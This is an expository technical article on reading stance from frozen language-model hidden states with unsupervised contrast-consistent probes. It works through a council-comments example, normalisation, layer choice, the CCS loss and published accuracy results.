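# Reading stance from frozen language-model hidden states without labels, and the risk of spurious directions

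## Frozen hidden states, small heads and what counts as a stance

Reading stance from frozen hidden states means sorting texts by the opinion they express, using a language model's internal activity instead of its written answers. A language model turns any text it processes into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Researchers copy these numbers, leave the model unchanged (frozen), and fit a very small function, the head, that turns the numbers into a score. Most heads learn from examples that people have labelled. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed that a head can also learn from unlabelled examples if each text comes in two versions that end in opposite answers (a contrast pair). Its tasks included factual questions, the sentiment of reviews and the topics of news articles, but not stance, so using the method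 to read stance means extrapolating from those results.

The running example is a city council that proposes a four-day working week at full pay for its staff and receives 3,000 public comments. The council wants to know whether each comment is for or against the proposal, but nobody has labelled any of them.

### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for "week" comes to depend on whether "ruinous" or "overdue" came before it. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state.

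*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses hidden states of 2,048 numbers at 29 levels of the model. It keeps only those at the last token of the prompt, which still makes 59,392 numbers per question. Researchers usually choose the last token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only the hidden states there can reflect the whole text. The model also produces the first token of its reply from that position.

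A linear head has one weight for every number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its weight and sums the products (the sum is the dot product, written $w \cdot h$), adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this same form on last-token hidden states, trained with labels, to look for grammaticality.

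In a small example with three numbers in the hidden state, one comment gives $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and the head has weights $w = (0.8, 0.3, -1)$ and bias $b = -0.1$. The dot product is $1.6 - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$. Adding the bias gives 0.7, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.67, a mild "for". A second comment with $h = (-1, 0.5, 1)$ gives a total of $-1.75$ and a probability of about 0.15, so "against". The weights $w$ form an arrow in the space of hidden states, called the readout direction, and the score depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. Two comments can differ greatly in topic, length and spelling and still get the same score, as long as the resulting differences in $h$ are perpendicular to $w$. With 2,048 numbers in the hidden state instead of three, the head has 2,049 learned values, made up of 2,048 weights and one bias.

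### Why the model stays frozen and the head stays small

The literature mostly calls such heads probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two steps. An original model, trained once on its own task, supplies the representations, and a separate classifier then learns to map them to some property. If the second step also changed the model's weights, the hidden states would shift to suit the new task, and a good score would show what the combined system can learn about stance rather than what the hidden states already contained. This problem is worse when measuring a model's own opinion, since retraining could change that opinion. Freezing also saves compute because each text goes through the model once and every later experiment uses the stored vectors.

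A large head can undo the benefit of freezing. If the hidden state preserves enough of the original text, the head can learn to detect stance itself, much as it could from the raw words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. They trained heads to tag each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kinds of head to predict those tags, which a head can do only by memorising the tag for each word.

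| Head | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |

The extra capacity raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on random labels, which a head can only memorise. The linear head also memorises, reaching 71.2% on the random labels. The test does not carry over neatly to stance, because, as Belinkov notes, giving each word a random label suits properties of words, and it is less clear how to build an equivalent for properties of whole sentences.

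Pimentel and colleagues, as reported by Belinkov, argue against preferring small heads because the most complex head gives the best estimate of how much information about a property the representation contains. There is also evidence that linear heads miss some information. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe work in which a non-linear head recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones across several languages. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), non-linear heads are acceptable in principle, but a positive result from an arbitrarily powerful one may come from the head's own expressive power.

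Specifying the head's purpose resolves much of this dispute. If the question is whether the hidden state contains any information about stance, Pimentel and colleagues are right, and the answer will nearly always be yes, because the words themselves are largely recoverable. The more useful question is whether the model has already computed the stance and stored it in an accessible form, and a small head is better for testing that. Training without labels is another reason to keep the head small, because extra flexibility gives it more ways to satisfy the training objective with something other than stance. Even a small head shows only what is readable, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

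### Stance, and how it differs from tone

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) defines stance detection as determining from a text whether its author is in favour of, against or neutral towards a target, which may be a person, policy, movement or proposition. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) still uses the categories favour, against and none.

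The stance of a text depends on the target. The same tweet can count as "in favour" when the target is the legalisation of abortion and "against" when the target is the pro-life movement. The text need not mention the target. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example of a tweet attacking Mitt Romney, from which a reader infers support for Barack Obama. A person can dislike both, so the label records only which reading is more probable. Such indirect cases are hard to classify. The classifier that Mohammad and colleagues trained on labelled tweets scored 62.5 out of 100 where the tweet expressed an opinion about the target, and 37.9 where the opinion concerned something else. (The score averages the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall, over "favour" and "against", and then over targets.) A comment to the council that only complains angrily about pointless Friday meetings belongs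 to the harder group.

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, and it needs no target. It can differ from stance. The comment "I am sick to death of managers who call burnout dedication. Give us the four-day week already, you cowards" is furious in tone but supports the four-day week. A note can also be warm and friendly while asking the council to drop its idea. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example of negative tone with a favourable stance: "The policy is harsh but necessary".

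Tone carries some information about stance but is a poor substitute for it. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) seems to go too far in calling the two orthogonal, citing tweets such as one that is positive in tone but opposes legal abortion. Mohammad and colleagues had people label the same tweets for both, then measured how well a perfect sentiment detector would predict stance, using the best mapping from tone to stance for each target. Averaged over five targets, it scored 53.1, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance and 58.0 for a classifier trained on word and character sequences. With all targets pooled, it scored 57.2, below the 65.2 for always guessing the most common stance. A head trained without labels could therefore learn only tone and be mistaken for a partly successful stance head.

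### Whose stance?

Another comment might read, "My boss says a four-day week would finish us. She said the same about email." The boss opposes the proposal, and the commenter, who is making fun of her, presumably supports it. The language model that processes the comment might give another answer if asked for its own view. All three stances could leave traces in the same hidden state at the last token, and the formula $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ doesn't specify which one is being measured.

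Even datasets labelled by people mix the author's stance with the stances of people the author quotes. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to count a tweet as support if they could not infer the author's own position but the tweet echoed somebody else's favourable one in a quotation or a retweet. That rule is sensible for Twitter, but it would work badly for council comments that quote opponents in order to answer them.

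The line between a quoted speaker and a simulated one blurs when the prompt has the model write as a particular person, such as a factory owner or a union organiser. The closest experiment concerns truth. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, which can lead a model to continue in the role of someone who gets things wrong. Most of their models were largely unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of the head trained on its hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%. What a model writes can therefore differ from what a head finds in its hidden states. This result applies to stance only with care, because a correct answer stays correct whoever is speaking, whereas the factory owner and the organiser hold different stances. A reading should stay the same when the speaker changes if it is meant to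 capture the model's own stance, but not if it is meant to capture the speaker's.

Here, a model's "own stance" means only the answer it would give when asked for its view. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) measures this from the model's answers. The model rates a statement thirty times with a digit $d$ from 1 to 7, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and $(d - 4)/3$ converts each digit to a scale from −1 to 1. Repeating the procedure with reworded versions of the statement shows whether the stance flips.

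### Why do without labels

The most obvious reason to do without labels is the effort they take. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight people judge each tweet's stance towards a target. Agreement averaged 73.1%, and they dropped the 28% of items on which fewer than 60% of the judges agreed. A single classifier trained on all five targets also did worse than separate classifiers for each, so thousands of labelled tweets about atheism and Hillary Clinton would be of little help to the council. Careful labelling of even one topic still takes a lot of work in 2026. Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues (2026), in *MoPrO-SD*, had people label 2,000 tweets about vaccines, and reached an agreement of 0.778 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

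Labels also record how annotators interpreted a text, which may depend on their own views. A committed opponent of the four-day week could read sarcasm where a supporter reads enthusiasm. The size of this effect is unclear. The stance questionnaire of Mohammad and colleagues asked only about the tweet, so we cannot tell from its agreement figures whether annotators disagreed because the text was hard to interpret or because their own views differed.

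A model's own stance is hard to label in principle, because no outside answer key exists. One could use the model's replies as labels, but a head trained on them would learn to predict the replies, which can be read directly without a head.

The obvious alternative for the council is to ask a language model for the stance of each comment. Sabbaghan and colleagues tried this with five open models. With a plain prompt and no examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 73.5 out of 100 on the 2016 tweets (here the F1 average also covers the neutral class), while Gemma-3-27B scored only 37.8 on the vaccine tweets. A rewritten prompt raised Gemma's score to 66.0 on the same task, but the rewriting drew on its errors on labelled examples, so this approach required labels too. Larger models may well do better. Prompting is a serious alternative for detecting the stance that a text expresses, and the argument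 for an unlabelled head is strongest where the model's replies are themselves in doubt.

### Two conditions for success

First, the concept must be linearly readable, meaning that some choice of $w$ and $b$ separates "for" from "against" with few errors. Burns and colleagues put this hypothetically, saying that a small head would do well if one had labels to train it. Lee and colleagues insist that the claim is definitely true or false only for a stated model, layer, feature, dataset and tolerance for error. Their best example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear heads were poor at telling black pieces from white ones (62–75%) but almost perfect (99%) at telling "mine" from "yours", though only the definition of the feature had changed. Similarly, "in favour of the four-day week" might be hard to read at a layer where "agrees with the statement just quoted" is easy.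 Earlier studies in the same survey found that review sentiment and liberal or conservative perspective were linear in several models, which is encouraging but does not establish that stance is linear too.

Second, the training signal must single the concept out. Labels do this directly. Without them, Burns and colleagues rely on a logical property, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and hope that few other features in the model share it. Averaged over five models, heads trained with labels reached 83.7% accuracy (the supervised ceiling), and heads trained without them reached 71.2%. The higher figure is a rough measure of how much a linear head can read from the hidden states. Most of the 12.5-point gap is presumably due to the lack of labels, though some may come from the fitting procedure. A head that falls short in this way may be following a spurious direction rather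 than guessing at random. Such a direction satisfies the training signal but tracks something else, such as how angry the comment is.

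## Building contrast pairs and normalising their hidden states

To build a contrast pair, the council needs a template, a fixed piece of wording that names the target and has one slot for the comment and one for the answer. Filling the answer slot with each of two opposite words gives the two members of the pair:

> A resident wrote: "Nobody gets anything done on a Friday afternoon anyway. Let them have the day." Is the resident for or against a four-day working week for council staff? The resident is **for**

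> A resident wrote: "Nobody gets anything done on a Friday afternoon anyway. Let them have the day." Is the resident for or against a four-day working week for council staff? The resident is **against**

Each of the 3,000 comments appears twice, once ending in "for" and once in "against", which gives 6,000 texts. Building these pairs doesn't require knowing which ending is right. Burns and colleagues write the two members of a pair as $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. The signs only show which answer word was added. For their film reviews, $x_i^+$ was the text ending in "negative".

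The template also specifies whose stance to read, here the resident's, but it doesn't guarantee that a head will track that stance. To study the model's own stance, the council would drop the comments and use many differently worded statements about the four-day week, each in two versions, one ending in "agree" and the other in "disagree".

### What differs within a pair

The two texts above differ in their last word and in whether that word fits the comment. The council wants to know which word fits, which amounts to knowing the comment's stance.

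The template also ties other features to the answer. "For" is always the first option in the question and "against" the second. An answer may also repeat a word from the comment, as "against" does when a supporter writes "I am against wasting one more Friday on meetings". A model may process a repeated word differently from a new one.

For news topics, Burns and colleagues paired the right topic with a randomly drawn wrong one and shuffled which was "choice 1", so an option's position carried no information about whether it was correct.

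Contrast pairs can also be made from whole sentences, rather than by swapping an answer word. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal did this to test whether unlabelled heads separate harmful from safe statements. They built "concurrent" and "antagonistic" pairs and added a control set. Whole sentences read more naturally than a template, but they usually differ in several words, and a head could pick up any of the extra differences. For the council, swapping one word also takes much less work than writing 3,000 opposite comments.

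### Running the model

Each of the 6,000 texts goes through the frozen model once. In a model that processes text from left to right, the two members of a pair have identical hidden states at every token before the answer, so the council must take its vectors at the answer word or later. In a model with a separate encoder and decoder, the encoder produces the same vectors for both members unless it receives the answer. Burns and colleagues therefore put the answer into the encoder along with the question when they used the encoder's hidden states.

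The answer word does not have to come last. In a test on Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues put it near the start ("The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment") and still took the hidden state at the final token. Their head, trained without labels, reached 93.7% accuracy with DeBERTa, about the same as with the answer at the end. The test covered only sentiment. DeBERTa also processes text in both directions, so a left-to-right model might do worse.

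Storage is rarely a problem. In a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, 6,000 hidden states take up about 49 megabytes per layer, or 1.6 gigabytes for all 32 layers. The council can therefore store every layer and choose between them later.

### Subtracting the mean of each half

The answer word itself usually has a large effect on the hidden state. A head that detected only this word could give every "for" text a probability of one and every "against" text a probability of zero. Its two answers for each comment would never contradict each other, so it would satisfy the loss in CCS (Contrast-Consistent Search, the training method of Burns and colleagues), but it would classify every comment as supportive.

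Normalisation removes this shortcut. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the hidden state of text $x$, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the mean hidden states of the two halves, Burns and colleagues compute

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Suppose there are only two comments, one from a supporter and one from an opponent, and each hidden state has two numbers. The first number depends on the answer word, and the second is higher when the answer fits the comment.

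| Text | Hidden state | Mean of its half | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's comment, "for" | (5, 2) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Supporter's comment, "against" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Opponent's comment, "for" | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Opponent's comment, "against" | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before subtraction, the four-point gap between "for" and "against" in the first number is the largest difference in the data. After subtraction, the first number is zero everywhere, and the second is positive exactly when the answer fits. In general, subtraction gives each half a mean of zero, so both halves have the same average projection along any readout direction.

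If the council uses several templates, it should normalise the hidden states from each one separately, as Burns and colleagues did with their eight to thirteen prompts per dataset. The answer word may shift the hidden states differently in each template, and subtracting a single pair of means would remove only the average shift.

Burns and colleagues also rescale each half by the average length of its vectors. They call this step less essential, but it makes settings easier to reuse across models, because the raw scales differ enormously. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that, among texts with the same label, the average variance per hidden-state dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A learning rate or penalty that suits one model could be useless for the other.

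### What the subtraction leaves behind

Subtracting a mean removes only what is constant. Suppose the answer word shifts the first number more when the comment contains the word "against", as only the supporter's does. The supporter's two hidden states become (6, 2) and (0, 0), and the opponent's become (4, 0) and (2, 2). The means of the halves are still (5, 1) and (1, 1), but subtraction now gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the supporter, and (−1, −1) and (1, 1) for the opponent. The first number, which has nothing to do with stance, now separates the pairs as well as the second.

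No method could tell the two numbers apart from only two comments. Across 3,000 comments, the first number would sort them by whether they contain "against" and the second by stance. Those groupings probably overlap, since opponents presumably use the word more often, so a head that followed the first number could be mistaken for one that reads stance poorly.

A little algebra shows why better centring would not help. Write the hidden states of comment $i$ as

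$$\phi(x_i^\pm) = t_i \pm a \pm s_i f \pm b_i g$$

Here $t_i$ is whatever the two members share, such as topic and length, and $a$ is the constant effect of the answer word. The stance $s_i$ is $+1$ for supporters and $-1$ for opponents, and $f$ is the direction that marks whether the answer fits. Some other property of the comment, $b_i$, changes the effect of the answer word along a direction $g$. With bars for averages over all comments, subtracting the means gives

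$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^\pm) = (t_i - \bar{t}) \pm (s_i - \bar{s}) f \pm (b_i - \bar{b}) g$$

Normalising removes the constant $a$, but stance and the other property still enter in exactly the same way. Unequal numbers of supporters and opponents make $\bar{s}$ differ from zero, which matters when setting the threshold. Stance is an effect of the answer word that varies from text to text, so a procedure that removed all such effects would remove stance too. Normalising within clusters of similar texts can remove some of these effects, but only if the clusters do not follow stance.

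Real models appear to contain terms like $b_i g$ even for properties of no apparent use. Marks, in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about the locations of cities, half of which contained "not". He separated the statements with "not" from those without it and subtracted each group's mean from its hidden states, so that a linear head on LLaMA-2-13B could no longer tell the two groups apart. A head trained with labels could still tell whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present.

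One commenter's explanation is that the two features compete for the same internal components, so the model computes each slightly differently when the other is present. If so, such terms should be common but mostly weak. Another commenter, who paired the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews on a different model, got no more than 75% accuracy. A head can reach that just by detecting whether either feature is present, if the four combinations are equally common. The strength of these terms relative to stance probably varies a good deal between models, and nobody seems to have measured it.

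### Which token and which layer

Burns and colleagues used the last token of the last layer by default, "for simplicity". Other studies mostly support using the last token. Sadeghi and Becker found that it separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews better than the maximum over all tokens did, in all three of their models. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites studies in which averaging over tokens was less effective than using the last one in left-to-right models. It also describes earlier work in which the token of the exact answer did best. In the council's template, the answer word is also the last token, so both recommendations lead to the same choice.

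The last layer is a riskier default. Burns and colleagues found that middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA outperformed the final ones. Their wrongly answered questions did little to reduce the accuracy of the head trained on UnifiedQA's encoder, but the same questions cut accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which produces the reply.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested the choice of layer more directly by adding text after the answer. He reasoned that if a head detects whether a statement is true, a few harmless words at the end should not matter. He used question-answering and sentiment datasets on which a head trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

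On GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 28 layers, appending a full stop did not hurt the performance of CCS heads, but appending "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made heads on the last layer perform much worse. Heads trained eight layers earlier performed better with the same suffixes, though the two layers performed about equally without a suffix. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the suffixes had no effect at either depth.

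Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract information in its middle layers and discards what does not help predict the next token. After "Mark for this question:", the next token is likely to be a number, and the truth of the earlier statement may matter less. This cannot be the full explanation, because heads trained with labels still did well on the last layer with the suffix in place, which Roger admits he cannot explain. The information was evidently still there, but more likely it had become less prominent, so a head trained without labels fit something else.

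Most recent work on choosing layers uses heads trained with labels, for which the choice matters little. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a layer in advance at about 0.44 of each model's depth. Averaged over truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question, its AUROC was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), whose subject is closer to a model's own stance, found that heads across the mid-to-late layers pointed in nearly the same direction. It got its best results on Gemma-3-27B by reading the hidden state at the special token that closes the user's turn. Text after the content of interest is therefore not always harmful, at least with labels and a chat model trained to respond at that point.

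Another option is to combine layers instead of choosing one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains one head per layer (31 for Llama-3.1-8B) and another classifier to combine their scores, but both stages need labels.

*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) selects a layer without labels. It scores each layer on the shape of its hidden-state cloud, such as how evenly the variance spreads over directions, with a mild preference for layers about four-fifths of the way up. In encoder models evaluated with heads trained on labels, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 percentage points on average, and the layer the method selected beat the last by 1.2. The study tested left-to-right models only on multiple-choice questions, so it offers limited guidance for stance.

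Roger's suffixes show that low sensitivity in heads trained with labels does not carry over to heads trained without them. The council could sensibly start with a layer around the middle and text that ends at the answer word, then check that neighbouring layers give similar readings. How much the readings change with the template is a separate problem.

### A few very large activations

Some hidden states contain a few values far larger than the rest. These massive activations appear at a few token positions, often the first, and can be nearly the same whatever the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured ten models on Wikipedia text and found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. In Pythia-1.4B it accounted for 93% at layer 12 but only 11% at the final layer, so using a middle layer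 to avoid Roger's problem can make massive activations a problem instead.

Delisle and Tan's figures cover tokens at all positions, whereas the council stores one late token per text. In some models, storing only a late token is enough to avoid the problem. The table gives the share of variance in the top direction before and after Delisle and Tan left out the first token.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first |
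|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The Llama result depends on the special token that marks the start of a text. Without that token, the top direction still held 91% after the first position was dropped.

Subtracting the mean helps if every stored state has the same spike, but not if only a few do. Suppose one state in a hundred is shifted by 100 units along some direction, and the ordinary variance in every direction is 1. The variance along that direction becomes about $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 + 1 = 100$, so any method based on finding the direction of greatest variance will find the spikes first. Averaging over tokens also makes the result depend on the length of the comment, because a spike of size $M$ at the first of $n$ tokens adds $M/n$ to the average.

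The remedy is to compare the length of every stored vector with the median and drop a pair if either member is extreme. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, and the top direction's share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, a threshold of twenty times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75%, so the council should check how lengths are distributed at its chosen layer before setting a threshold.

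## Training the head with consistency and confidence losses

With the hidden states normalised, the council can train the head. The head applies the same weights and bias to both versions of comment $i$, which gives two probabilities:

$$p_i^+ = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) + b), \qquad p_i^- = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) + b)$$

In a head that reads stance, $p_i^+$ is the probability that "for" is the right ending, and $p_i^-$ is the probability that "against" is right. The council knows only that the two endings contradict each other, so one probability should be high and the other low. CCS trains the head with a loss based on this constraint.

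### The two terms

Burns and colleagues add two penalties for each pair and average the sum over all $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ (p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2 \right]$$

The first penalty, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. The table lists both losses for a few pairs of probabilities.

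| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither loss is enough alone. A head whose weights and bias are all zero gives every text a probability of 0.5, so its consistency loss is zero even though it doesn't distinguish between texts. The confidence loss penalizes this solution, but a large negative bias can bring the confidence loss close to zero by giving both endings of every comment a probability near zero. The sum of the two losses is zero only when the pair of probabilities is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

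Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as the logical rule that every statement is either true or false. This rule fits factual questions better than stance. A resident may have no opinion on the four-day week, or may only be asking when the consultation closes. Neither ending is right for such a comment, but the loss is still lowest when the head strongly favors one of them.

### A bias towards low probabilities

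A head that ignores the comments cannot get its loss below 0.20. If it gives every text the same probability $p$, the loss is $(2p - 1)^2 + p^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$, which is smallest at $p = 0.4$. Zero weights and a bias of about −0.41 produce this probability.

Nothing about the task makes 0.4 a better guess than 0.6, yet at (0.6, 0.6) the loss is 0.40. The difference comes from the confidence term, which is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probability close to one is just as confident but does nothing to reduce it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this with a symmetric version:

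$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-)^2$$

With this term, constant guesses of 0.4 and 0.6 both give a loss of 0.20. The term also changes the loss for ordinary pairs. For example, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2) are mirror images, because subtracting each probability in the first pair from 1 gives the second pair in reverse order. The original loss is 0.10 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second, while the symmetric loss is 0.05 for both.

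Both versions remain in use, so loss values from different papers are not directly comparable. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) gives the original term, and Schouten and Bloem (2025) use the symmetric one in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

### From random weights to a reading

Training starts from random weights, and its first steps mostly strengthen whatever leaning those weights produce. Suppose the untrained head gives one comment the probabilities (0.52, 0.48). They add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. The confidence loss depends only on the smaller number, so training lowers the 0.48. The sum then falls below one, and the consistency loss pushes the 0.52 up. If the random weights had given (0.48, 0.52), the same steps would have moved the comment towards "against".

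A single comment can therefore end up on either side. But the head uses the same weights for every comment, so the loss can fall far only if a single direction separates most of the pairs. Whether training finds such a direction can depend on the initial weights.

For this reason, Burns and colleagues train ten heads from different random weights and keep the one with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. Each run makes 1,000 passes over the training data at a learning rate of 0.01, using AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and, by default, also shrinks the weights slightly. To test how robust the method was, Farquhar and colleagues instead trained with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, which shows the variation between runs that a figure from the best of ten hides.

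After training, $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the resident is in favour. They rarely agree exactly, so Burns and colleagues average them:

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

For (0.8, 0.3) the average is 0.75, so the reading is "for". Rewriting the formula as $\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p^+ - p^-)$ shows that the reading is "for" whenever $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. Both probabilities come from the same increasing function with the same bias, so this happens exactly when

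$$w \cdot \left(\tilde{\phi}(x^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x^-)\right) > 0$$

The bias $b$ cancels, as does any shift that lowers both probabilities equally, so the original confidence term's tendency to push probabilities down probably does little harm to the final readings. The sign of the result depends only on the difference between the two hidden states, even though the loss treats them separately.

The loss also does not determine which end of the direction means "for". Burns and colleagues tried both in their evaluations and reported the higher accuracy, which the council cannot do.

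### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Two datasets covered review sentiment, two covered text topics, and the other six covered inference, story endings, common sense and questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer, and trained on 60% of them.

Zero-shot prompting, the baseline for CCS, asks the model directly without giving it any solved examples. Calibrated prompting shifts the threshold until half the predictions fall on each side. This helps on balanced data, such as the datasets in this comparison, and it raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

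| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflates its prompting score.

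Most of the four-point average advantage over prompting comes from T5, where CCS gained 12.7 points. Across the other four models, the average gain is under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse. But CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. It could also work with very little data, sometimes a single contrast pair, although results from so few examples varied widely between datasets.

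Sentiment was much easier than the average task. On Amazon reviews, the CCS head for DeBERTa reached about 94%. Schouten and Bloem obtained similar results with a newer model, Llama-2-7B, averaging 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on IMDB film reviews. These are the closest published tasks to the council's, but accuracy on the council's task will probably be lower. Reviewers usually state their opinion openly, whereas a comment such as "She said the same about email" leaves the reader to infer the stance.

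Burns and colleagues also trained heads on one dataset and tested them on the others. Heads trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 71.2% for heads trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suggest that right and wrong answers differ more sharply in the hidden states on easy tasks, which would make the direction easier to find.

The transfer result is some evidence that these heads had learned more than tone, since tone helps little in deciding whether one sentence implies another. Burns and colleagues did give the heads some help by normalising each new dataset with its own means, but the council could do the same when applying a head trained on reviews to its comments. In reviews, however, an answer that fits the text nearly always fits the tone too. In the furious comment that supports the four-day week, the answer that fits the text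 does not fit the tone, and success on other tasks does not show which of the two the head would track there.

Later results for CCS on other tasks are lower. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reran CCS with the original training settings. CCS reached 67% on solutions to maths problems (GSM8K), 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 53% on comparisons of assistant replies (Alpaca). These figures already use the best layer and the better of the two signs for each dataset. A newer method, which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, scored 77%, 91% and 68%. CCS is therefore no longer the obvious choice if only accuracy matters.

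### Unequal numbers of supporters and opponents

All ten datasets in the 2022 study contained equal numbers of both answers, but the council can't balance its comments without knowing their stances. Suppose 2,700 of its 3,000 comments support the proposal. If supporters count as +1 and opponents as −1, the average stance is 0.8. Subtracting the means puts supporters at $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ along the stance direction and opponents at $-1 - 0.8 = -1.8$. The two endings of most comments then lie close together along that direction, and the head needs very large weights to be confident about them. A property shared by half the comments, such as mentioning Fridays, has an average of 0, so it stays at +1 or −1 and may give a lower loss.

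Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unbalanced training data on Llama 3.1 8B. The first task was to tell correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones. When every training solution was correct, CCS did much worse than with balanced data, which fits the argument above. When every training solution was incorrect, it did at least as well as with balanced data, which the argument does not predict. This may be because the signal is stronger in some incorrect solutions than in others, so subtracting its average leaves part of it behind. In the second task, separating safe from malicious computer commands, no unlabelled method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe.

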